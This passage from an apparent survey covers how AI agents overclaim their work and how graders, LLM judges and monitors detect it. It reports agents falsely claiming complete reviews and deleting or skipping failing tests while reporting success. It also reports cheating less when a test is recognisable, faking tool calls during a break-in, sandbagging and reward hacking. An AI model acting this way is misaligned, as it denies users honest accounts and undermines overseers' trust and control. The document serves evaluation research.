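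To measure coverage, Smyth and colleagues listed the lines in each file that appear nowhere else in the scenario. They counted a file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of a tool call by the agent or one of its helper agents. This threshold is generous, since a keyword search that returns one such line from a long file is enough. An LLM judge then received the agent's report and the list of untouched files, and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out, or claimed a complete review.

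| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading. That rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The models' reports also misled in different ways. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model, but left the gap out of its report in another 66%. Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or claimed there was none.

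Each scenario contained one to four planted defects. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. The false claimants missed more because they left text unread. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of these runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot. But a reader of an honest report knows that part of the folder still needs checking.

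Telling agents to delegate to helpers improved coverage but did not fix the agents' failure to report gaps. In a separate experiment with six of the models, agents did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% (depending on the model) of the reviews that remained incomplete despite delegation.

### Why the rate is much lower in ordinary use

Serious misreporting is much rarer in real coding sessions. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 sessions for the research organisation Transluce. An LLM judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and in 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a check mark.

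Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. The 80.4% covers only incomplete runs. Across all OverclaimBench runs, 54.6% ended in a misleading report, which is a fairer comparison with Zhang's 1.8%. Zhang's figure counts only severe overselling, which had to be blatant and persistent, show malicious intent, or have significant consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to production. A false claim to have read one more file would rarely qualify.

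The tasks differ too. Smyth and colleagues used large folders with scattered evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying their rates to all agent work. The detection methods also differ. A program can count untouched files exactly, while Zhang's judge had to find a discrepancy somewhere in a transcript, and Zhang designed the judge's instructions to avoid false accusations of severe misconduct.

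So the OverclaimBench rate applies to long, tedious reviews, while Zhang's covers serious incidents across everyday coding. Zhang's rate was also many times higher in the public sessions than in Transluce's own. Differences in users, tasks or models could explain that gap, and Zhang cautions that the data cannot support comparisons between models.

### The newest models

OverclaimBench tested Claude Fable 5 but not Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. That month, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the new model on tasks that offered a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on average. The next lowest rate was about 30%, for Claude Opus 5.5.

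When peralice first skimmed the attempts that the grader had flagged, Fable 5.2's explanations made them look like false alarms. But the grader was right, because the explanations gave slightly different numbers from the ones in the code, and the difference materially changed what the solutions did.

Fable 5.2 also cheated less when it was told about the test. In one environment, adding a sentence that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a recognisable test can make a new model look more honest than it is.

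In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, 0.8%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

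If each scenario ran five times, 0.8% is one attempt in 125 and 4.1% is about five in 125, and chance could easily produce that difference. The gap between those models and Gemini is far too large to be chance. But Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of peralice's attempts and 4.1% of Gray Swan's, so the rates depend heavily on the scenarios. Gray Swan's test also covers actions such as tampering with a scorer, and an agent can avoid those and still exaggerate what it did. Neither source measures how often the newest models overclaim on an ordinary file review.

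### Grading from evidence

A grader can check an agent's report against the record as part of scoring. It splits the report into claims narrow enough to check, looks for evidence on each one, and tests the claim against that evidence before scoring the rubric. The evidence comes from the transcript and from the final state, meaning the files, databases and messages as the agent left them. For example, the final state can show that a spending report exists, but only the transcript shows which account the agent consulted to write it.

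*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a grading system that works much like this but starts from the rubric instead of the sentences in the report. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. One of the rubric's 30 criteria requires the Amazon total in the saved report to match the account data.

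An investigator model searches the saved report and the transcript with queries that return short passages. It finds a total of $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the transcript's account data. It writes each finding as a claim and cites the location of the evidence. A separate verifier then retrieves the text from that location. Ordinary code compares exact values, and a fresh model call handles claims that need interpretation. That call sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning cannot influence it.

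If the location contains nothing, the verifier rejects the claim. Another component accepts a verdict on the criterion only when verified claims support it, and stores those claims as a receipt. Here the two totals disagree, so the criterion is unmet. SAURON also marks a criterion unmet if it exhausts its search budget before reaching a verdict.

Sanayei and colleagues compared SAURON with human labels on 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks. Because people marked only about 30% of the criteria unmet, a grader that always answered "met" would look fairly accurate. They therefore used the F1 score for unmet criteria,

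F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of flagged criteria that people also marked unmet and *R* is the share of unmet criteria that the grader flagged. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, SAURON had a *P* of 0.94 and an *R* of 0.97, for an F1 of 0.96. Gandalf, the strongest rival, scored 0.92 and cost 30% more to run. A judge that read only the agent's response scored 0.65.

Removing SAURON's access to the transcript lowered F1 by 0.15, while removing the verification of claims lowered F1 by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Access to the record therefore contributed much more to SAURON's gain than double-checking the investigator did, although 0.03 is a large share of the few errors that remained.

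An evaluator with access to the full transcript can still miss deliberately planted faults. Sanayei and colleagues planted 637 faults, including fabricated claims and actions that silently failed, and paired each with a clean version. SAURON flagged 97% of the faulty versions and 2% of the clean ones. Gandalf, given the full transcript, flagged 74% of the faulty versions and 7% of the clean ones. On faults where the agent's claims conflicted with the final state, Gandalf flagged clean versions more often than faulty ones.

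SAURON did much worse on errors that nobody had planted. On TRAIL, a collection of real agent transcripts in which people marked the errors, it located 73% of the marked errors in general assistant tasks and 43% in programming tasks. It got both the location and the type right for only 44% and 10%, respectively. TRAIL doesn't include the final state, which is half of SAURON's evidence, but the 97% still probably overstates how well SAURON would catch an agent's natural mistakes.

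### From "all tests pass" to a verdict

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a rounding error in an invoicing program, and the agent reports, "Fixed. All tests pass." Under the rubric, the finished program must pass its original tests, and the report must describe the testing accurately.

The sentence "all tests pass" contains several claims, and a grader has to check them separately.

| Claim | Evidence | Finding |
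|---|---|---|
| The agent saw the full set of tests pass | Its only full run, early in the transcript, ended with 3 failures out of 212 | False |
| The tests in its latest run passed | It ran 14 invoice tests, and all 14 passed | True |
| That run covers the finished program | It edited the discount code afterwards | False |
| The tests are the original ones | It marked one failing test to be skipped | False |

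The grader then restores the original tests in a copy of the finished program and runs them. One fails and 211 pass. The work meets neither the program criterion nor the reporting criterion.

If all 212 tests had passed, the agent would have met the program criterion but not the reporting criterion, because it would have reported a result it never observed. An agent that wrote "I ran only the 14 invoice tests, which pass" would meet the reporting criterion even though its program was broken. A careless grader could miss both the broken program and the unsupported report by searching the transcript for "passed" and stopping at the 14 invoice tests.

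### Agreement with people, and cost

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Gandalf, a grading agent that uses the file-opening part of this method. Gandalf inspects the graded agent's work in its original format, using a terminal and a file editor. For instance, it can follow a formula through a spreadsheet, where a judge that received only text might see just a number. It works on a temporary copy under a separate user account, so it cannot change the work it is grading.

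Dücker and colleagues tested Gandalf on 24 investment-banking tasks of a kind that takes a banker five hours on average. Two bankers judged each of 2,464 criteria, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. Gandalf reached an F1 of 0.864 with Gemini 3 Flash. Archipelago, which converts the changed files to text before judging them, reached 0.852 at almost five times the cost.

Opening the files helped only modestly. Gandalf made errors on 9.2% of the banking criteria, compared with 11.1% for AutoRubric, which saw the transcript but could not open the files. On a set of personal-assistant tasks, Gandalf's F1 was 0.955 and AutoRubric's was 0.934, but AutoRubric cost less than a fifth as much. AutoRubric becomes expensive when transcripts are long, because it sends the whole transcript again for every criterion. Grading a single banking task with AutoRubric and GPT-5.4 cost $189.

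*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 software tasks from staff-level engineers. Its grader reads the transcript, inspects and runs the code, and treats test results as evidence instead of as the score. Of the 1,287 criteria, 90 concern truthful reporting, and an attempt fails if it misses any one of 66 of those 90. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark, passing 52.2% of its attempts.

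On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Opus made more repairs, so a grader that counted repairs would have scored it higher. But it began its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained, and it failed the task. Sonnet's report described the one bug it had fixed, the checks it had added, and what it could not fix without the actual data.

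| Grader | Human labels | Agreement with people | Agreement between two people | Cost of grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 2,586 personal-assistant criteria | 97.5% | – | About $3 per task |
| Gandalf | 2,464 banking criteria | 90.8% | 92.1% | About $0.41 per task |
| Candidate graders for sudo L7 | 293 verdicts on software criteria | 85–86% | 85% | Not published |

The tasks and underlying models differ, so the table can't be used to rank the graders. Gandalf and the sudo L7 candidates agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, which is close to the most that these labels can show. Of SAURON's 65 disagreements with people, 62 came from a different interpretation of the criterion, usually a stricter one, rather than from misjudged evidence. Clearer criteria might therefore help SAURON more than a better search would.

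The sudo L7 result needs more caution. When the three candidate graders agreed with each other, the engineers saw their verdict before confirming or overturning it, which could have raised the agreement between engineers and graders. GPT-6 Sol, which grades the public leaderboard, was not one of the candidates, although Heiner and colleagues compared it with other graders internally. Two of the candidates agreed with the engineer about equally often on single criteria, but in choosing the better of two attempts, one matched the engineer on 14 of 15 pairs and the other on only 9.

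### Judging each step

Checking whether a step happened is easier than judging whether it helped. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 67,000 human labels on the steps of agents that operate a computer through its screen. The 305 tasks break down into 2,814 subgoals. For each step, people recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

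The scores below are macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no"), out of 100. The judge is GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, which was the best judge overall.

| Question about the step | People | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it for? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal possible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

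The judge is nearly as good as people at recognising finished work, but much worse at recognising progress. It also seldom notices that a subgoal is impossible. People labelled the subgoal impossible in 15.3% of cases and the judge in 5.1%. Answering "possible" every time would score about 46, so the judge's score of 61.9 is weak. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol reason more made it even less likely to call a subgoal impossible.

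This weakness matters for displays of effort because an agent pursuing an impossible subgoal can generate a long record of real but pointless actions. Claude Opus 5 sometimes took more than 50 steps irrelevant to any subgoal, even in tasks where it completed every subgoal. A judge that reliably measures completion would score such a run correctly but could not reliably identify the wasted steps. However, the judge cost only about 80 cents per task, while a human annotator needed between 5 and 20 hours.

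### Checking citations

A citation is also a claim about a record, so a grader can check it in the same way. The grader first looks up the title, authors and year to see whether the source exists and whether the link leads to it. Then it reads the cited passage and decides whether it supports the sentence. If the answer came from an agent, the grader can look in the transcript to find out whether the agent opened the source.

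Suppose a report states that a drug halved the number of hospital admissions and cites a trial. The trial exists, the link works, and the transcript shows that the agent opened the page. But the page gives a fall from 10% to 8%, a reduction of a fifth, so it doesn't support the claim. A judge that checked only that the source exists would still reward the citation, as Search Arena's voters rewarded irrelevant citations.

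Automated lookups can make a real source look invented when the database lacks an entry for it, or make an invented source look real through a loose match. Naboulsi, who measured how often models fabricate citations, therefore treats the check as an audit with its own error rate. Naboulsi contrasts this with a test that plants a detectable opportunity to cheat, where a program can determine with certainty whether the model took it. The unique lines in OverclaimBench give similar certainty about whether text from a file reached the agent, but no comparable marker shows that a source supports a claim.

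### Real work that achieves nothing

A report can match the transcript and still describe wasted effort, such as the unnecessary tool calls that models make during mathematics problems. In one sudo L7 task, a user of a charity app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, and 267 tests passed. But the app could already split donations, and Opus had come across the relevant code. Although the tests really did pass, the app ended up with two systems for one feature. The grader caught this only because an engineer had written a criterion about the existing feature.

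Reading a file doesn't guarantee understanding it either. In OverclaimBench, runs that touched every file still missed about a third of the planted defects. Reading one line was enough for a file to count as touched, and 17.8% of these runs read less than half of the lines.

### Gaps in the record and false alarms

A grader can wrongly accuse an agent if part of the record is missing. Coding tools store the activity of helper agents in different places, so Smyth and colleagues had to collect those records before measuring coverage. Otherwise a file that only a helper had read would have counted as untouched. SAURON treats unresolved criteria as unmet, which prevents an agent from gaining credit through missing evidence but can also deny it credit for work it did.

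Agents can also falsify the record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The evaluation organisation METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the incident, a finding cited by Smyth and colleagues. A grader therefore needs a log that the agent cannot edit. For sudo L7, Heiner and colleagues capture code changes independently of the project's settings and copy in the rubric only after the agent has finished.

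People cannot read transcripts on this scale by themselves. METR spent roughly $400,000 on model use to analyse the Hugging Face material, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). Simple monitors are good at ranking transcripts by how suspicious they are. In METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), the best monitors scored a transcript with reward hacking higher than a normal one about 96% of the time. For sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, they did so 91% of the time.

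Good ranking can still produce more false alarms than real catches. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, which appears to describe Hall and Thompson's study, reports a detection rate of about 98% for reward hacking but 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only 40% of alarms point to a real problem.

Even a careful auditor can produce that ratio. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 transcripts contain reward hacking, about the rate at which Zhang found severe overselling in public sessions. An auditor that catches 98% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the 98,000 clean transcripts finds 1,960 real cases and raises 2,940 false alarms. At the rates SAURON achieved on planted faults, 97% and 2%, it would still find 1,940 real cases and raise 1,960 false alarms. When misconduct is rare, lowering the false-alarm rate improves the list of flagged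 transcripts much more than catching the last few cases does.

False alarms are harmful when an accusation automatically changes a score. Naboulsi notes that since August 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis has given zero to attempts it flags as reward hacking on one coding benchmark. SAURON requires the auditor to point to the exact event in the transcript, so a person can at least check an accusation without rereading the whole run.

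Auditors can also learn to exaggerate. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. When they rewarded it for how concerning its findings seemed, or for correctly naming the hidden behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Basing the reward on comparisons between pairs of investigations worked better, but keeping false alarms low also required including target models with no hidden behaviour. When these made up half of the training batch, the auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99 out of 100.

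## Testing a judge for bias

The basic way to test a judge for bias is with matched pairs, in which both answers are equally correct but only one has the effort cue. If the judge prefers the answer with the cue more often than chance would explain, the cue is influencing its verdicts. Because length bias varies so much between judges, Soumik advises developers to test the judge they use.

To test whether a judge prefers padded answers, a tester takes correct answers to questions with known solutions and writes a second version of each, with extra sentences that add no information. The judge sees every pair twice, in opposite orders, and a preference counts only if the judge picks the same version both times.

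Suppose the judge has a consistent preference on 200 pairs and the padded answer wins 120 of them, or 60%. The standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* pairs is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 53% to 67%. It excludes 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the preference could be slight or quite strong. With 50 pairs and the same 60%, the interval would run from 46% to 74%, and the test could not rule out chance. Treating the verdicts from both orders as 400 independent results would make the interval misleadingly narrow, because each pair supplies two of them.

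The tester also has to report how many pairs produced no consistent preference. Suppose the judge saw 800 pairs and contradicted itself or called a tie on 600 of them. If the padded answers won 120 of the remaining 200 pairs and lost 80, padding gained only 40 more wins than losses across all 800.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, since an extra sentence may make an explanation clearer. A judge's preference for an edited answer may therefore be reasonable if people also think the edited answer is better. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) checked this by having six computer-science graduate students compare 500 edited answers with the originals. Three students rated each pair. Half of the edits changed the length and half changed the emotional tone.

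### Giving the cue to the wrong answer

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) applied the matched-pair test to citations. In each pair, one version added source titles, citation markers or similar features but no new facts. On 200 pairs based on general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%.

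The last two figures do not show that those judges were neutral, because all three judges could also declare a tie. Zhao and colleagues therefore also subtract the plain version's win rate from the cited version's, as Soumik did for formatting.

A harder test pairs a wrong answer that has the cue with a right answer that lacks it. On 150 pairs, including some where the right answer had the cue instead, the judges chose the right answer at least 93% of the time. Even GPT-5.5, which strongly prefers answers with citations, rarely chose a plainly wrong answer because it had them.

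The errors in that test were deliberate changes to the final answer, which may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* starts with pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. A model then rewrites both, weakening the cue in the better answer and adding it to the worse one. This can produce subtler cases, but the rewriting may also change the quality of the answers.

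The tester also needs to measure the judge's accuracy on the same pairs without the cue. If accuracy is 90% without citations and 75% when the wrong answers have them, the citations lowered it by 15 points. If accuracy is 75% both times, the judge is weak on the subject and the test shows no bias towards citations.

### When a judge calls everything a tie

A judge that calls every pair a tie would pass the matched-pair test. To catch such a judge, Zhao and colleagues used 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion, but the cited answer left out or weakened a necessary step in its evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the more complete plain answer in 91 of the pairs.

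The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the plain answer every time when given an ordinary prompt. Their preference for citations therefore seems to matter most when two answers are otherwise similar.

Firmer instructions to ignore citations made some judges miss real differences in completeness. When told to put correctness first, Claude chose the more complete answer only 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79.0%, and both called the rest ties. The strictest prompt cut GPT-5.5's rate to 2%, but Zhao and colleagues wrote that prompt to require ties, so results from the milder correctness-first prompt are a better guide to ordinary use.

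A two-step method avoided most of this loss. The judge first rewrote each answer without its citations, noting how complete and specific the support was, and then compared the rewritten versions. All three judges chose the better answer at least 97% of the time, but the method cost more than five times as much as a single call. However, because the first step records missing support, it may do much of the judging.

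### Deleting content and adding padding

In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores for long reports depend on the reports' content. They used language models to identify the questions that 3,079 Chinese financial research reports typically address, and divided these questions into 8,160 yes-or-no checks. To answer yes, the judge must point to a passage in the report, and a program retrieves the original text so that the judge cannot invent a quotation.

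Researchers took 30 reports written by AI agents and deleted every passage that answered a particular question. The average score for the affected questions fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the judge, and from 0.57 to 0.19 with GPT-6 Luna. Scores for questions that shared none of the deleted passages barely changed. A judge that scored reports on general impression or length would have lowered every question's score a little.

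Wang and colleagues also made the reports 40% longer by adding irrelevant text or repeating paragraphs. DeepSeek scored even the unchanged reports 2.5 points lower the second time, on a scale of 0 to 100, so they compared the longer reports with this second scoring. DeepSeek's scores were 1.1 points higher with irrelevant text, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 3.2. The estimates for repeated text and for the other judge were smaller, and chance could explain all of these differences.

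With only 30 reports, the test could miss a gain from padding of up to about 3 points. Claude Opus 5.5 led the second-placed agent by only 2 points, and the agents in third to seventh place were within 1.5 points of one another, so padding could change the ranking without the test detecting it. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many reports.

RubricAtlas largely passes the padding test, but the padding was easy to recognise. Wang and colleagues did not test on-topic text with no substance, which is probably closer to what a policy would learn to write. Their main score also measures whether an analysis is present without checking that it is correct, so an invented comparison with a rival company could still earn credit.

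### Attacking a rubric before training on it

A judge can apply a rubric exactly as written and still reward a bad answer if the rubric itself is wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 169 tasks in which the supplied evidence cannot support the required conclusion, so an honest answer has to acknowledge that. Each task comes with a certificate that lists what an answer may and may not claim.

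The test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence, without seeing the certificate.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible, whether or not it is honest.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score that answer and a prepared honest one.
4. Opus 5 checks the attacking answer against the certificate.

The rubric counts as exploited if the attacking answer violates the certificate but scores at least as well as the honest one.

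One task requires a single exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no trials of prevention, so no valid reasoning could derive that number from it. A Claude Sonnet model nevertheless wrote a rubric that gave 20 points for answering 0.0% on prevention, as if a lack of trials meant no chance of benefit. The rubric gave another 25 points for justifying the number and explaining how to derive it, which rewarded a display of reasoning. The attacking answer gave 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

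Qin and colleagues compared rubrics from 11 models on 150 of the tasks. The attacks succeeded against 8% of Opus 5's rubrics and 26% of GPT-5.4 mini's, with the other models in between. On 45 tasks selected because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%.

Rubrics written to match the certificates were never exploited on those 45 tasks. This suggests that better rubrics are possible, although the result is partly guaranteed because the same certificates determine which answers count as violations. A general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence helped less, reducing the exploitation rate for Claude Sonnet 5's rubrics from 67% to 49%. The smaller reductions for two other models could be due to chance.

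The rates depend heavily on which model checks the certificates. For one set of 45 attacks, with the rubrics and scores unchanged, the exploitation rate was 33% with Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The method is therefore better for comparing rubrics under one checker than for estimating how often rubrics fail. It also involves no training. The attacker reads the rubric, whereas a policy in training usually has to discover the rubric's weaknesses from the scores.

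### Why overall agreement can mislead

Developers often validate a judge by comparing its scores with people's across a large set of questions. A judge can do well on this measure and still choose the worse answer to every question. Suppose people give two answers to an easy question 90 and 80, and two answers to a hard question 40 and 30. The judge reverses each pair, giving 80 and 90, then 30 and 40. Its scores still have a correlation of 0.92 with people's because it rates the easy question's answers higher than the hard question's.

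Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. The overall correlation was 0.47. It fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, which left only the differences between answers to the same prompt.

What matters to someone using the judge to choose an answer is how much better its choices are than random ones:

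recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice),

where each term is an average reference score. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. If random choices averaged 60 out of 100 and the best choices 80, GPT-5's choices would average about 64.

One reason was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and often gave competing answers the same one. Asking it to compare two answers directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. In a stricter test with four answers per prompt and a limit on computation, direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately.

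Landesberg also cites evidence that comparing answers directly can strengthen a judge's biases, so a developer who switches to direct comparison should repeat the matched-pair test. Agreement within prompts probably matters for training too, since GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, but Landesberg did not train any models.

### Labels based on correctness

A test also needs labels that do not share the judge's bias, as human votes may do when people favour long answers too.

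In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) scored judges against known solutions instead of votes. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and selected 350 pairs with one right answer and one wrong one. Because the same model wrote both answers, they tend to be similar in style. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong.

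On MT-Bench, whose labels come from human judgments, Llama 3.1-70B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored between 79.0% and 79.5%. On JudgeBench, they scored 52.3%, 56.6% and 64.3%, respectively. Testing these judges against human preferences did not reveal the considerable difference in how well they recognised correct answers.

GPT-4o's 50.9% with a simpler prompt is better than random guessing, although Tan and colleagues describe it as no better. A judge that guessed independently in each order would be right both times only 25% of the time. The models are also old, and even in this study, o3-mini reached 80.9% at its high reasoning setting.

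JudgeBench supplies wrong answers with subtle errors. Its paired answers look alike, so it does not measure effort bias by itself, but a tester could add citations or padding to the wrong answers and measure how far the judge's accuracy falls. This test would be more demanding than one that uses planted errors.

### Cues that judges do not mention

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether a judge's explanations reveal what influenced it. They put false labels on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories, then swapped the labels without changing the text.

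GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72% of the time when that answer was labelled as written in 2025 and the second as written in 1950. It chose the first answer 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the labels in any explanation, and both cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges. Swapping the date labels on stories changed Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, and its explanations again never mentioned the dates. Two judges mentioned the dates of factual answers more often, Gemma 3-27B in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%.

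When a judge mentions a factor in its explanation, that isn't good evidence that the factor influenced its choice either. Qwen mentioned the authors' supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual answers, but swapping the ethnicity labels changed its choices by only 3 points.

The two studies share authors, datasets and some GPT-4o results, so they are not independent. The judges are older models, and the labels describe who wrote an answer or when, rather than the effort behind it. A judge can reasonably consider the date of a factual answer, since one from 1950 may be out of date, but that is harder to justify for a story.

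Zhao and colleagues found a different problem with explanations when they tested citations. When the cited version won, the judges almost always mentioned its sources. They presented the citations as a merit, often calling the answer better supported or easier to verify, although the citations had added nothing to it.

One remedy, proposed in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, is to make the judge collect evidence before it forms a preference. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, with passages from the source document. It cannot change these notes, and it scores the answers from them alone. This made its verdicts and explanations less sensitive to false labels on summaries.

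### Repairs during training

A repair that works on a fixed set of answers may fail when a policy can adapt to it. The evidence above for stricter prompts, locked notes and direct comparisons all comes from fixed answers, as does the evidence for statistical length correction.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested a repair during training. At each step, their method randomly removes some of the rubric's criteria from the reward:

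*R* = Σ *m*ₖ*w*ₖ*s*ₖ / Σ *m*ₖ*w*ₖ.

Here *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, *s*ₖ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, and *m*ₖ is 1 if the criterion is kept and 0 if it is dropped. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. When half the criteria are dropped, a policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organised" earns credit for it on only about half of the steps.

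Over many steps, each criterion keeps about the same relative influence. Yang and colleagues suggest that the method works by making the reward for any single trick less dependable, but they present this as an intuition and have not established it.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, scored the policy's answers to separate benchmark questions. The table gives Sonnet's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600, and the best score the run without dropout reached at any point.

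| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped | Best score without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout raised late scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. It slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the largest model's science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

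Late in training, the outputs without dropout gave the appearance of effort. They consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. GPT-4o mini's scores kept rising while Sonnet's fell.

Dropping criteria individually works less well when several criteria in a rubric reward the same thing. If two criteria both reward clear headings and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes that reward 50% of the time, and it improved Sonnet's scores further in both subjects at every model size.

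The last column of the table suggests a simpler remedy, which is to keep the best version from the run without dropout. That version scored higher than the late-training average of any dropout run. Its score is somewhat inflated because it was the highest of about 30 noisy scores, so the developer should confirm the choice on questions that weren't used to make it. Developers can also combine the two methods, since the best scores with dropout were about as high or slightly higher.

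These held-out checks need questions outside the training set and a judge other than the one that supplies the reward. Comparing answers with known solutions, where they exist, is better still, as Zhou did with the hidden anchor. A second judge can share the first one's weaknesses, so people should also read a sample of the outputs at each check. Liu and colleagues discovered their policy's trick of refusing requests this way.

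Bias tests also go out of date as the policy changes, because its wrong answers can become more convincing to the same judge, as they did in Zhou's self-play experiment. A developer can build new matched pairs from the policy's latest answers, using cues that have recently become more common. A monitor like CHERRL's detection agent could find those cues.

If a new test exposes a bias, the fix needs testing too. In one case, penalising copying led a model to refuse most questions. Yang and colleagues showed that held-out scoring can reveal a decline during training. None of these studies tested whether repeating matched-pair tests during training, and correcting the judge each time, produces a better policy.
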